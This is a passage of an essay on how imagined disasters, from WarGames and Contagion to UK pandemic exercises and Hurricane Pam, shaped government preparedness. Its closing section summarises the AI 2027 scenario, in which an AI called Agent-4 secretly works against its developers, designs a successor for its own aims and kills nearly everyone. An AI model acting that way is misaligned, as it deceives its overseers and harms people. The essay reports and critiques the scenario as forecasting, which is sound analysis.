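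Heavy bombing of London began on 7 September 1940. Nineteen days later, 25,000 people were in the region's rest centres, as the shelters were now called. In one Stepney school, 200 to 300 people shared ten pails and coal scuttles as lavatories, and a centre in Bethnal Green had two spoons and a blunt knife. The public was angry, and ministers went to see the centres. The government then paid for improvements, and a lull in the bombing that winter gave it time to make them. By the middle of 1941 the region had 780 centres with room for about 105,000 people.

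Titmuss concludes that visions of panic-stricken crowds and mutilation "had obscured the plain and humdrum problems" of keeping families and cities going. This is a historical version of the displacement argument, and Titmuss had read thousands of the government's papers. But he says the most important reason for the slow progress was financial. The Treasury made local authorities pay to care for their own homeless residents, while the state paid for refugees from other areas, and few authorities wanted to spend money on those terms before a war that might not come. Even a government with a calmer picture of the war might therefore have neglected the homeless.

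Preparing for mass death did some good. Titmuss thinks the government's precautions may partly explain why fewer people died than it had expected, and evacuation clearly helped, since casualty rates fell steeply even a few miles from central London. The threat of air raids also gave officials a reason they had lacked in peacetime to immunise children against diphtheria. Titmuss partly defends the planners, because they had a duty to consider the worst that might happen and could not have known that Germany would wait a year before bombing London.

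Some precautions made everyday life more dangerous. Accidental deaths among old people began to rise in 1939, before the heavy bombing, and Titmuss takes this as a sign that the blackout was responsible. Between 1939 and 1941, accidents killed about 4,500 more people over 65 than the pre-war figures would suggest. About 130 children drowned in emergency water tanks the authorities had set up on bombed sites and elsewhere. In these cases the overlap between preparations, k in the earlier worked example, was negative.

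Britain between the wars shows better than any experiment that a vivid scenario can lead to preparations poorly suited to the real danger. It is much weaker evidence about fiction. Titmuss names no novel or film that changed a decision, and the number behind the planning came from real raids and the Air Staff's calculations. He says that officials, as citizens, were not immune to the public mood, and that by the late 1930s they and the public expected much the same war. We can't tell how much the stories frightened officials and how much official forecasts inspired the stories.

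### A teenager and the Pentagon's computers

The link between story and decision is much easier to trace with *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager looking for computer games unknowingly connects to a military supercomputer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched the film at Camp David that June. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* recounts that a few days later, on 8 June, he described the plot at length to cabinet members and congressmen and asked whether something like it could really happen. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, looked into it and, according to MIT Technology Review (2016), told Reagan a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think".

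In September 1984, the year after he watched the film *WarGames*, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of computer and communications systems. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose book *Dark Territory* made the story famous, told Knowledge at Wharton that it was the first national security directive on the subject and that it reads much like today's government papers. The film's plot was unlikely, but it depended on a real weakness, since the armed forces had connected their computers without thinking much about who else might get in. Better security also protects against spies and thieves, who were a more likely threat than a bored teenager, so preparing for the film's disaster helped with others.

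But the directive also put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of securing every computer network in the country, including those of businesses and private people. Kaplan (2016) explains that the law barred the NSA from spying on Americans, and that Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, got Congress to override the directive with new legislation. Kaplan also identifies the directive's main author as Donald Latham, a former NSA analyst who was then the Pentagon's liaison to the agency. Vessey had given Latham the job of answering Reagan's question, and the resulting directive gave the NSA a great deal of new power.

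Computer specialists had worried about break-ins for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, warned about the dangers of linking computers in 1967, and the screenwriters of *WarGames* consulted him. The film therefore brought his warning to a president who had not heard it or had not paid attention. Without the film, somebody would presumably have written a similar directive eventually, but it is hard to explain why the work began in June 1983 without Reagan's question.

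*WarGames* also contains a slower danger. It opens with a surprise drill in which some of the officers who control nuclear missiles refuse to turn their keys, and the military responds by replacing the officers with a computer. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of change. Reagan asked whether outsiders could break into the machine, a problem an existing agency could take on, but nobody seems to have asked how the machine came to be in charge.

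### A novel about a virus

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), a mad scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. Its victims seem to have a cold and then begin to chew off their own lips and fingers. President Clinton read the novel, and in April 1998 he met with scientists and cabinet members to discuss bioterrorism. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in a Time article from the Covid-19 pandemic, says that he held the meeting because he had read the novel, and that the briefing impressed him so much that he had the experts brief other senior officials. In October he signed a budget with about $51 million for a civilian stockpile of drugs and vaccines, which became the Strategic National Stockpile.

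Experts attacked the science at once. "No way in hell it would work," said C. J. Peters of the CDC in MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998). The article complained that the government wanted $300 million to prepare for an attack that might never come, when tuberculosis had killed 3 million people in 1997 and malaria perhaps 2.7 million. Peters guessed that Ebola and similar viruses killed about 6,000 people a year, or perhaps ten times as many. The article also pointed out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried at least nine biological attacks in the early 1990s and failed each time.

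The complaint that fear had distorted priorities is reasonable, but the stockpile money might not otherwise have gone to tuberculosis or malaria. Congress might have spent it on something else or not at all. The danger was also less fanciful than the article suggested. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people, and the stockpile supplied antibiotics to people who might have inhaled the spores.

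Clinton had other reasons to worry about germ warfare, which he told the *New York Times* in 1999 kept him awake at night. *Time* lists several real attacks that had also made him think about preparedness, including the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Lakoff's *Unprepared*, a history of preparation for health emergencies, describes a group of advocates who argued from the mid-1990s that the country was dangerously vulnerable. They included Donald Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, and Richard Clarke, who advised Clinton on counter-terrorism. As with *WarGames*, people in the president's government already had a plan when the novel reached him.

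Even after the novel came out, many security officials weren't convinced that a large biological attack was a credible threat, according to Lakoff. To persuade them, the advocates staged an exercise in June 2001 in which well-known public figures played government officials responding to a smallpox attack and ran out of vaccine.

The early focus on deliberate attack left the stockpile poorly supplied for Covid-19. In early 2020 it held enough smallpox vaccine for every American, although the last known case of smallpox anywhere was in 1978. It held only about 12 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect hospital staff, while health officials estimated that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. The government had given out about 85 million respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that anthrax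 vaccine had taken nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget for most of the previous decade. The United States ordered 500 million respirators after the pandemic had begun.

It would be unfair to blame Preston for the missing masks. In the twenty years between his novel and the pandemic, budgets, contracts and lobbying by a vaccine manufacturer also shaped the stockpile, and the attacks of 2001 probably did more than any book to keep officials thinking about anthrax. Preston had himself written in *Time* in 1999 that new viruses were reaching people without the help of terrorists and that air travel would spread them quickly. The stockpile his book helped create was only partly useful against such a virus because the government, though it had the warehouses and the means of delivery, had filled them mainly for a different emergency.

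### How *Contagion* ends

Steven Soderbergh's *Contagion* (2011) follows scientists and officials trying to stop a new virus that kills a quarter or more of the people who catch it. Even after they find a vaccine, supplies are so short that the American authorities draw birthdays in a lottery to decide who gets it first. Villagers in China kidnap an epidemiologist to obtain doses.

On 3 February 2021 Hancock told the radio station LBC that the film *Contagion* had helped to shape Britain's plans for vaccinating people against Covid-19 (Grafton-Green 2021, *Matt Hancock tells LBC how film Contagion alerted him to global vaccine scramble*). He said the most stressful moment in the film comes after the scientists have succeeded, when there is a huge row about who gets vaccinated first. He had therefore insisted on enough doses for every adult to have two, and had asked for clinical advice on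 the order of priority early enough to publish it in August or September 2020. *Sixty seconds on . . . Contagion* (Iacobucci 2021) reports that he insisted on 100 million doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine instead of 30 million. Britain secured 407 million doses of various vaccines in all, about six for every resident, according to *Covid*, a BBC report on the same interview.

Hancock added that he "wouldn't say that film is my primary source of advice on this". He knew that demand would be huge if a vaccine worked. But a former adviser in his department told Sky News that Hancock would keep referring to the end of the film. None of the other cases includes both a decision-maker's own account and a colleague's, so the evidence that the film was on his mind is good. The evidence that it changed the order is weaker. Hancock gave the interview when the vaccination campaign was going well,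 and a minister might enjoy telling such a story about a success. Britain also had an expert committee to advise on who should get vaccines, and it would surely have drawn up a list anyway. Canada ordered even more doses per person, and nobody seems to have credited a film.

*Contagion* may have helped because it was realistic. Its scientific adviser, the epidemiologist Ian Lipkin, said that getting the details as accurate as possible took a long time. Britain's pandemic plans concentrated on influenza, whereas the film is about a new virus and the wait for a vaccine. But the film had been out for nine years when Covid-19 arrived, and there is no sign that it had made Britain better prepared. It helped a minister foresee the next problem once the disaster was under way.

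Hancock may also have drawn a selfish lesson from the film. He told LBC that he would not settle for a contract that let the Oxford vaccine go to other countries before Britain. If every health minister drew the same lesson, each would order early and too much, and the scramble that worried Hancock would get worse.

### Terminators in the Pentagon

Officials have also referred to films when discussing AI, but nobody has yet documented a decision that depended on one. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Reynolds (2023) collects several examples from US defence officials. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed the "Terminator conundrum", the problem of what happens when a machine that can kill has AI and nobody can know what it is thinking. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its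 competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad.

Reynolds argues that such references encourage an arms race by making it sound dangerous to fall behind, and that they hide the ordinary uses of AI already changing how armies fight, such as sorting intelligence and suggesting targets. Armies can hand part of a decision about killing to software without building humanoid robots. This is the nearest thing in official circles to the argument that fiction hides a gradual loss of control. However, his evidence is what officials said. He doesn't show that the Pentagon neglected the risks of targeting software because its leaders were thinking about *Terminator*, and the same leaders were paying for that software.

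Work's remark is also closer to the slow danger than it sounds. He worried that a country that kept people in charge would lose to one that didn't, not that the machines would rebel. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pressure on companies. Work used the film to explain this quickly to people who had never thought about it, though they may have remembered only the robots.

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, a film in which a self-aware AI sinks a submarine and threatens the world's governments. Reed suggested that the film gave Biden more to worry about if he wasn't already concerned. But the White House had already announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023, just over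 a week after the film opened in American cinemas, so officials must have negotiated most of them before Biden could have seen it. The order also covered discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers, none of which the film is about. Even if the film made Biden more worried, his government did not concentrate on rogue AI alone. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

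### Good anecdotes and old worries

People remember these cases partly because they make good anecdotes. Bostrom's good-story bias applies to the story of a president who is frightened by a film and changes national policy as much as it does to stories about the future. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* and The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* both rely on Kaplan's account, so they are one piece of evidence rather than two. Details also change in the retelling. Kaplan told his Wharton interviewer that Reagan signed the directive ten months after Vessey's answer, but the dates make it about fifteen.

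To know whether films influence governments, we would also have to count the cases that nobody writes about. Reagan watched hundreds of films as president, and nearly all of them led to no directive. Leaders also make most of their decisions about disasters without having seen a film on the subject. Suppose, for illustration, that presidents see 200 films about some disaster, and that the government prepares for it after ten of them. If the government would have done the same anyway in nine of those ten cases, films made the difference once in 200 times, yet all ten could be reported as examples of a film changing history. Nobody has compiled the real figures.

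The other difficulty is that officials often had the worry before they met the story. The Air Staff calculated its figure of 50 casualties per ton 12 years before *Things to Come*. Latham knew about the weaknesses of military computers, and Henderson and Clarke were already warning about germ weapons. The stories are still relevant, because a warning can stay in a department for years without reaching anyone who can act on it. If a plan has a one in ten chance each year of getting a president's attention, it will wait ten years on average. A film that gets the plan heard at once brings it forward by about a decade, even though the film adds nothing to it.

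A film can speed things up this way only if somebody has a plan ready. Reagan asked Vessey, who knew whom to consult. If a president watched a good film about a country that slowly stopped needing its citizens and asked whether something like that could really happen, it is hard to say which general or department would have to answer.

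## Official inquiries into rehearsed disasters

Governments also imagine and rehearse disasters themselves. Officials write a planning scenario, which sets out how an emergency might unfold and how many people it might kill, and then hold exercises in which ministers, doctors and police officers practise their response. These exercises are relevant to the argument about fiction because they show how a single imagined disaster affects an institution. They also leave better evidence than a president watching a film does, because an inquiry can demand the minutes and ask officials under oath what they did next.

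The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, is the most detailed official inquiry into a rehearsed disaster. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. But after hearing from 68 witnesses, Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report* that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

### Two scenarios and the gap between them

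The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that then ran emergency planning, sorted dangers into groups and described each group with one "reasonable worst-case scenario". According to its documents, each scenario should be challenging but plausible, and was meant for planning, not as a prediction. It had two scenarios for infectious diseases, one for a flu pandemic and one for an outbreak of a new disease other than flu.

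| Year of assessment | Flu pandemic: deaths | Flu pandemic: casualties | New disease: deaths | New disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Covid-19 was a new disease on the scale of a flu pandemic. By June 2023 more than 225,000 people in the UK had died with it, over a thousand times as many as in the new-disease scenario of 2019 and a little over a quarter as many as in the flu scenario. (The comparison with flu is rough, because the flu figure assumed no countermeasures, whereas Britain had lockdowns and then vaccines.)

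The figure of 200 deaths came from SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and barely affected Britain. The expert committee advising the Department of Health had said that another outbreak of a new respiratory disease was likely but that nobody could yet estimate its size. The department still used SARS as its only model. Planners who read the assessment were therefore told that a new disease might fill a few wards but would not spread nationwide. They also read in every assessment between 2008 and 2019 that a national contingency plan for SARS existed. Hallett asked the government for this plan, never received it, and doubts that it was ever written.

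Planning for flu was sensible. When Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, a senior official told him that the chance of a flu pandemic in any year was about 3%, based on three in the twentieth century. At that rate, the chance over ten years is about 26%. Hallett accepts that flu was and remains the biggest predictable threat of this kind. She criticises officials for letting one scenario stand for every pandemic, although another coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable after SARS and after MERS, a deadlier coronavirus first identified in Saudi Arabia in 2012.

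Officials made the same error as the people in the fault-tree experiment, who paid too little attention to causes that were missing from the diagram. They had no separate scenario for a large outbreak of something other than flu. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her staff did not have the capacity to plan for several pandemics at once. That is a fair point, but adding a third scenario for a large non-flu outbreak would have exposed the gap with little extra work, even if nobody had time to write a full plan for it.

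Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the government's handling of swine flu, had also warned officials in 2010 that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a forecast. Films encourage a similar mistake, but the scenarios' readers were professionals, and the documents included instructions not to make it.

### What the 2011 strategy left out

Britain had one strategy for pandemics when Covid-19 arrived, and it dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die if there were no effective treatment. For the 67 million people living in Britain in 2020, this means

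67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

Local planners were to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in three weeks. Officials thought it would be impossible to stop a new virus from spreading through the country, or even to delay it by much. The strategy therefore covered caring for the sick, advising the public and managing deaths, and encouraged healthy people to carry on as normal. It relied on people to follow advice voluntarily, with legal restrictions only as a last resort.

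The department thought the strategy would also work for other respiratory diseases, which officials summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". But it had no plan for testing and tracing contacts at scale, mass quarantine or screening at the border, and the Treasury had no plan for the economic effects of asking people to stay at home. Britain had a separate system for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases, which traced each patient's contacts and had specialist units with eight beds in total for airborne infections. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, the health protection agency, said his staff used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. The country could therefore follow up a few hundred cases or manage hundreds of thousands of deaths, but had no system for outbreaks between those sizes.

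When Covid-19 came, the government largely abandoned the strategy within weeks. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that lockdown was improvised, with no guidelines on when to impose it or what it should achieve. Officials had to build mass testing and tracing almost from nothing.

Hancock told the Inquiry that officials had planned to deal with the disastrous effects of a pandemic instead of preventing them, and that this was a much bigger error than planning for flu. He has an interest in saying so, since he was responsible for the strategy for a year and a half before he abandoned it. But Jeremy Hunt, his predecessor, agreed, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he "half" agreed.

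If they are right, "the wrong pandemic" is a slightly misleading phrase. Slowing the spread of a severe flu would have saved lives too, so a country that imagined the right virus could still have prepared badly for it. But planning for flu made it easier to neglect slowing the spread. BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* explains that officials hoped to deploy flu vaccines quickly and use antiviral drugs in the meantime, which made stopping infections seem less urgent.

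A real but mild disaster also misled officials. The 2009 swine flu pandemic officially killed 457 people in the UK, and Hallett thinks it lulled the government into a false sense of security. BBC News attributes the 2011 strategy to a belief that the next pandemic would be mild as well. That seems unlikely, because the strategy allowed for more than 800,000 deaths. Officials seem instead to have been complacent about Britain's ability to respond, since many of its stockpiles were hardly used in 2009. Warnings don't always make a society more alert, because a false alarm, or a real one that ends well, can leave officials overconfident.

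### Rehearsing a coronavirus

Britain rehearsed for coronaviruses as well as flu. The Inquiry's list of 14 key exercises between 2003 and 2018 includes six about flu and six about coronaviruses (SARS, MERS and an invented one). The other two concerned Ebola and dangerous infections in general.

Exercise Alice was the closest of them to Covid-19. The Department of Health commissioned it in February 2016 after England's chief medical officer raised concerns about MERS. In the scenario, three patients arrived in hospital, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants around a table in London discussed protective equipment and how to expand testing. They also considered using hotels for isolation and asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak in 2015.

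They came away with 12 actions, including a plan for increasing the number of tests, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of compulsory quarantine and voluntary isolation. The department was supposed to assign each action to someone but did not. Christopher Wormald, its most senior civil servant, said that officials pursued some of them in part. They never finished the work on South Korea or on quarantine. The department conceded in September 2020 that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

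Staff had learned much the same in 2003. After SARS reached Britain, officials rehearsed it in Exercise Shipshape and noted the importance of contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity. Participants in a similar exercise in Northern Ireland that December decided that they had spent too little time on how to stop the virus spreading. A modest scenario was enough to reveal these weaknesses, and a more realistic one was not needed.

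Alice was still too small to expose the whole problem. It did not examine what would happen if tracers lost track of the outbreak, and no exercise in any of the four nations rehearsed mass testing, mass tracing or a lockdown. Nor did anyone compare Alice with the flu exercise held eight months later and ask how Britain might slow a new disease that behaved like MERS in one respect and like flu in another. According to Hallett, people rarely asked such "what if" questions. Few outsiders could ask them either, because the Local Government Association, whose members run public health locally, did not learn about Alice until the autumn of 2022.

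South Korea and Taiwan did better with similar knowledge. After its MERS outbreak, South Korea created extra isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could increase testing quickly, and it began finding and isolating Covid-19 cases in January 2020. Hunt thinks Britain might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from such countries, but the Inquiry heard only that a combination of their methods might contain such a virus. The more relevant difference is that South Korea had recently experienced an outbreak, while British officials had only discussed one for a day. A rehearsal may be too weak a substitute for a real disaster to sustain funding.

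### Eight out of 22

Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, was much larger than Alice. More than 950 representatives of government departments, health services, prisons and local emergency bodies took part, and ministers held four practice meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The imaginary flu pandemic was in its seventh week and expected to kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people.

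The exercise began in the seventh week, so nobody could practise stopping the virus early. Most films about robot revolts also begin too late for prevention.

Cygnus did show how badly prepared Britain was for the disaster it had chosen to rehearse. The report on the exercise concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons, many of them about hospitals, social care and managing the dead. In February 2017 Prime Minister Theresa May and other members of a National Security Council sub-committee agreed to look at a wider range of scenarios, at encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home, and at more radical ways of controlling transmission. All three would have been useful in 2020, but the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, set up to do the follow-up work, left them out of its work plan.

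The board had promised to complete everything by early 2018. It did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the ministerial sub-committee above it never met after February 2017. BBC News reports that officials had completed 8 of the 22 recommendations by June 2020. According to evidence that Hallett quotes, they had partly completed about 8 more and had not completed the other 6 at all.

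The exercise may even have made ministers less worried. Hancock said that when he took office he found it reassuring that Cygnus had taken place and that a board was dealing with the results. An exercise with nearly a thousand participants looks like preparation. But if an institution treats rehearsal as a substitute for buying equipment and training staff, it can put in more effort without being better protected. Claims that rehearsing disasters increases preparedness should be judged by what an institution can do afterwards, not by how many people took part.

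Officials had drafted emergency legislation for a flu pandemic and made progress on plans for managing deaths, and both were useful against COVID-19. *COVID: how incorrect assumptions and poor foresight hampered the UK's pandemic preparedness*, an article whose author had access to confidential planning documents at the time, reports that officials applied lessons from Cygnus and related exercises in February 2020. They prepared for a range of outcomes, the worst of which had up to 80% of the population infected, half of them with symptoms. People in government had not forgotten the exercises, but they had little time left to act on them, because building testing capacity takes longer than writing estimates.

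### A rehearsal for Brexit

One reason for the delay clearly shows both displacement and transfer in the same officials. In 2018 and 2019 the government prepared for a no-deal Brexit under the name Operation Yellowhammer. The Secretariat put these preparations first and paused nearly everything else, including much of its pandemic work. Officials in Scotland and Northern Ireland cancelled or suspended pandemic work for the same reason. The same small teams handled both, and Brexit took priority because it had a date, not because anyone had decided that a pandemic was unlikely.

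The preparations also turned out to be useful. Oliver Dowden, the Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19. He was defending his own record, but the government had recruited the extra staff he cited, about 15,000 people whom it could move to other work, and it had larger stocks of important medicines. Officials also understood supply chains better.

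We cannot tell whether the gains outweighed the losses. Hallett points out that the Readiness Board would not have finished its work on time even without Brexit, so Yellowhammer displaced less than it seems. But Yellowhammer prepared people for a disruption of trade, and nothing in it would have created a system for tracing infections. The episode matters to the argument about AI because a sudden event with a set date drew staff away from work on a danger without one. Gradual disempowerment would have no date either, so a government might postpone work on it indefinitely without anyone deciding to abandon it.

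### More scenarios, more exercises and outsiders

Three of Hallett's ten recommendations address the danger of rehearsing only one scenario. She recommends that the governments of the UK stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range, including how an emergency might be prevented, how several might combine, and how each would affect vulnerable people (recommendation 3). She also recommends that they hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, testing every stage from the first outbreak to several waves over a number of years (recommendation 6), and bring in "red teams" of outsiders to look for faults in plans and advice (recommendation 9).

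The three depend on one another. More scenarios are useful only if they differ, and officials who share assumptions may write several versions of the same pandemic. A red team is supposed to notice this, which is why Hallett wants it to include people who are good at criticising arguments but know little about the subject. Ministers can also challenge officials' assumptions. During Cygnus, officials asked Hunt to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, reasoning that it would save more lives overall. He refused, and officials then wrote new procedures for making such decisions.

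More frequent exercises would not solve the problem of actions that nobody takes on, though. Hallett therefore also recommends that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six, an action plan that assigns each action to someone. This may be her most valuable proposal, because Alice did not fail for lack of imagination. Publishing a list of its actions with nobody assigned to them would have embarrassed officials.

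Before her report, the government had included more general scenarios for pandemics in its 2022 risk assessment and published a biological security strategy in 2023 that promised regular exercises. In December 2023 it announced that outside experts would challenge its risk assessments, but Hallett objects that they would not examine its strategy or the advice ministers receive. She found many of these commitments vague, with few deadlines and no new money. In January 2025 the government accepted most of her recommendations in full or in part, and that autumn it held Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise since Cygnus nine years earlier. How much Pegasus helps will depend on how many of its lessons officials act on before the next pandemic.

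### New Orleans before the flood

American officials rehearsed the right disaster separately from the wrong ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security drew up 15 national planning scenarios to guide training and spending. Twelve were attacks with weapons such as a nuclear bomb, anthrax or nerve gas. The other three were a flu pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

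In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on how the Department of Homeland Security was preparing firefighters, police officers and other emergency workers. It found that most of the capabilities needed after a terrorist attack would also be useful in a natural disaster. But the law and presidential orders put terrorism first, and most of the grant money went to programmes aimed at it. Most of the local departments that answered the GAO's question disagreed that federal training and exercises covered all hazards. The next month Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people along the Gulf Coast.

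The flood walls in New Orleans failed largely because of how engineers had designed and built them, and extra hurricane drills for firefighters would not have strengthened them. Blaming the flood on the focus on terrorism therefore goes too far, though that focus could have made the response slower and clumsier.

In July 2004, 13 months before Hurricane Katrina, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gathered around 300 federal, state and local officials in Baton Rouge for eight days to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, floodwater poured over the levees into New Orleans, more than a million people had to leave, and over 60,000 died. The participants planned search and rescue, shelter and medical care after the storm, and some of these plans helped when Katrina struck. But follow-up meetings were delayed, partly for lack of money, and the plan was still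 a draft when Katrina arrived. Thousands of people without cars waited for days at the Superdome and the convention centre for buses out of the city.

In both Pam and Alice, officials imagined something close to the real disaster and identified much of what they would need, but did not finish preparing. The terrorism scenarios and the British flu scenario show a different failure, in which officials prepared for one kind of disaster and gave too little thought to others. A wider range of scenarios helps an institution that is rehearsing the wrong disaster, but finishing the preparations for the right one takes money and a named person with a deadline.

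Critics of *Terminator* tend to treat the choice of story as the main problem. Suppose everyone who matters had instead seen an excellent film about gradual disempowerment and held a two-day conference on what to do. Judging by the Pam and Alice exercises, the conference would have produced a good list of actions and a board to oversee them, but the board would have met less and less often.

### How much carries over

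Emergency planners' standard answer to the worry about preparing for the wrong disaster is all-hazards planning. They build abilities that many disasters require, such as clear chains of command, working radios, spare hospital beds and stores of food, and keep plans for specific disasters in reserve. When President Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979, it combined civil defence and disaster relief, partly because floods and bombs both leave people needing rescue and shelter. Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, both gave the Inquiry similar recommendations. Vallance said that nobody can keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some general capabilities are useful in all of them.

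The GAO's findings support the idea for disasters that share consequences. Rescuers can use the same boats and field hospitals whether a bomb or a hurricane has broken the levee. British officials could use their draft legislation, plans for managing deaths and Brexit staff against a virus they had not expected. All these measures help after the damage has begun.

Planners cannot transfer a capability they never built, and prevention usually depends on the particular cause. Flu planning gave Britain no tracing system because officials did not think tracing would stop flu. The earlier worked example used a fraction k for the share of preparation for one disaster that helps against another. That fraction hides this difficulty because it treats all effort as interchangeable, whereas the measures that contain an outbreak depend on one another. Suppose that testing, tracing and isolation must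 all work, and that each succeeds for 80% of infected people. Together they stop 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of the infected people from passing the virus on. Without tracing they stop almost none, however many tests the government buys, though a planner could truthfully report that two-thirds of the system was ready.

"Ready for flu, ready for anything" was a kind of all-hazards claim, and nobody had tested it. One way to test it would be to run an exercise on one disaster using a plan written for another, to see which parts still worked. The Inquiry's list includes no such exercise.

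Slow disasters are also hard for an all-hazards plan to handle, because the plan begins when somebody declares an emergency. Ministers then convene COBR, or a governor asks the president for help. Hallett noticed a similar problem in Britain's preparation for the pandemic. Health improvement had stalled and inequalities were widening, which made the population more vulnerable, but risk assessments focused on sudden events and gave little weight to this vulnerability. She distinguishes acute risks from long-term ones that gradually weaken a society's ability to cope. The government said in December 2022 that it would explore a process for assessing long-term risks, and a year later it promised more detail in 2024.

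Gradual disempowerment would belong with the long-term risks. Officials planning an exercise on it would have to choose a starting date from the many days when little seemed to happen.

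## Written AI scenarios and tabletop exercises

People who worry about AI have also begun to rehearse AI disasters on purpose. Some write scenarios, which follow one imagined course of events in as much detail as a novel but are meant as plausible forecasts. Others run tabletop exercises much like Exercise Alice, with players acting as officials or executives. Even realistic scenarios and exercises may leave people with a single picture of how things go wrong.

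### One story in detail

The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research until its systems are far better than people at every mental task. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the first few months, asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more gripping.

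In the podcast episode AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gives two reasons for telling a single detailed story. Few of the many people who say AI could take over work out what that would look like, and a story feels more pressing to readers than an abstract argument. He admits that detail makes a forecast less likely to be right. For example, *AI 2027* gives its AI a specific set of goals, and he recalls putting the chance of those exact goals at perhaps 10% or 20%.

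They also could not simply choose the likeliest event at each step. Suppose some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening in any month. In each month it probably won't happen, so a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will describe three uneventful years. But the chance of at least one such event in 36 months is

1 − 0.97^36 ≈ 0.67,

or about two in three. A realistic scenario should therefore contain some unlikely events, and Lifland thinks that theirs probably has too few. This is a fair reply to Bostrom's worry about good stories, because a forecast can also be too dull. However, the writer still has to decide which unlikely events to include, and dramatic ones come to mind most easily.

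When the team started writing the scenario in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could do essentially all human work was about 2027. By publication it had moved later, although the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. Lifland says moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they made few such changes. Readers took the date more literally than intended. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

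### Two endings

In the story, OpenBrain's researchers find signs in autumn 2027 that their newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own aims, and politicians and generals come to rely on the successor's advice. The United States and China then agree to replace their AIs with a joint system, without realising that the AIs have designed it for their own benefit. In mid-2030 the new system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. The resulting superintelligence obeys the committee, a handful of people who happen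 to use their power fairly well.

Lifland and his coauthors think the race ending is more likely. They wrote the slowdown ending partly to show what success might require and partly, Lifland says, because a single ending would have made them look too certain. They tried to write a good ending in which people needed much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but could not make the international politics believable. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger of superintelligent AI, suspects the slowdown ending is even less realistic than the authors believe.

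Both endings follow from the same events, in which one company leads a race with China and builds a deceptive AI that improves itself within months. The second ending therefore does little to widen the range of dangers readers consider. It may even lead them to give a takeover extra weight, as people did in the fault-tree experiments when one branch was split into two.

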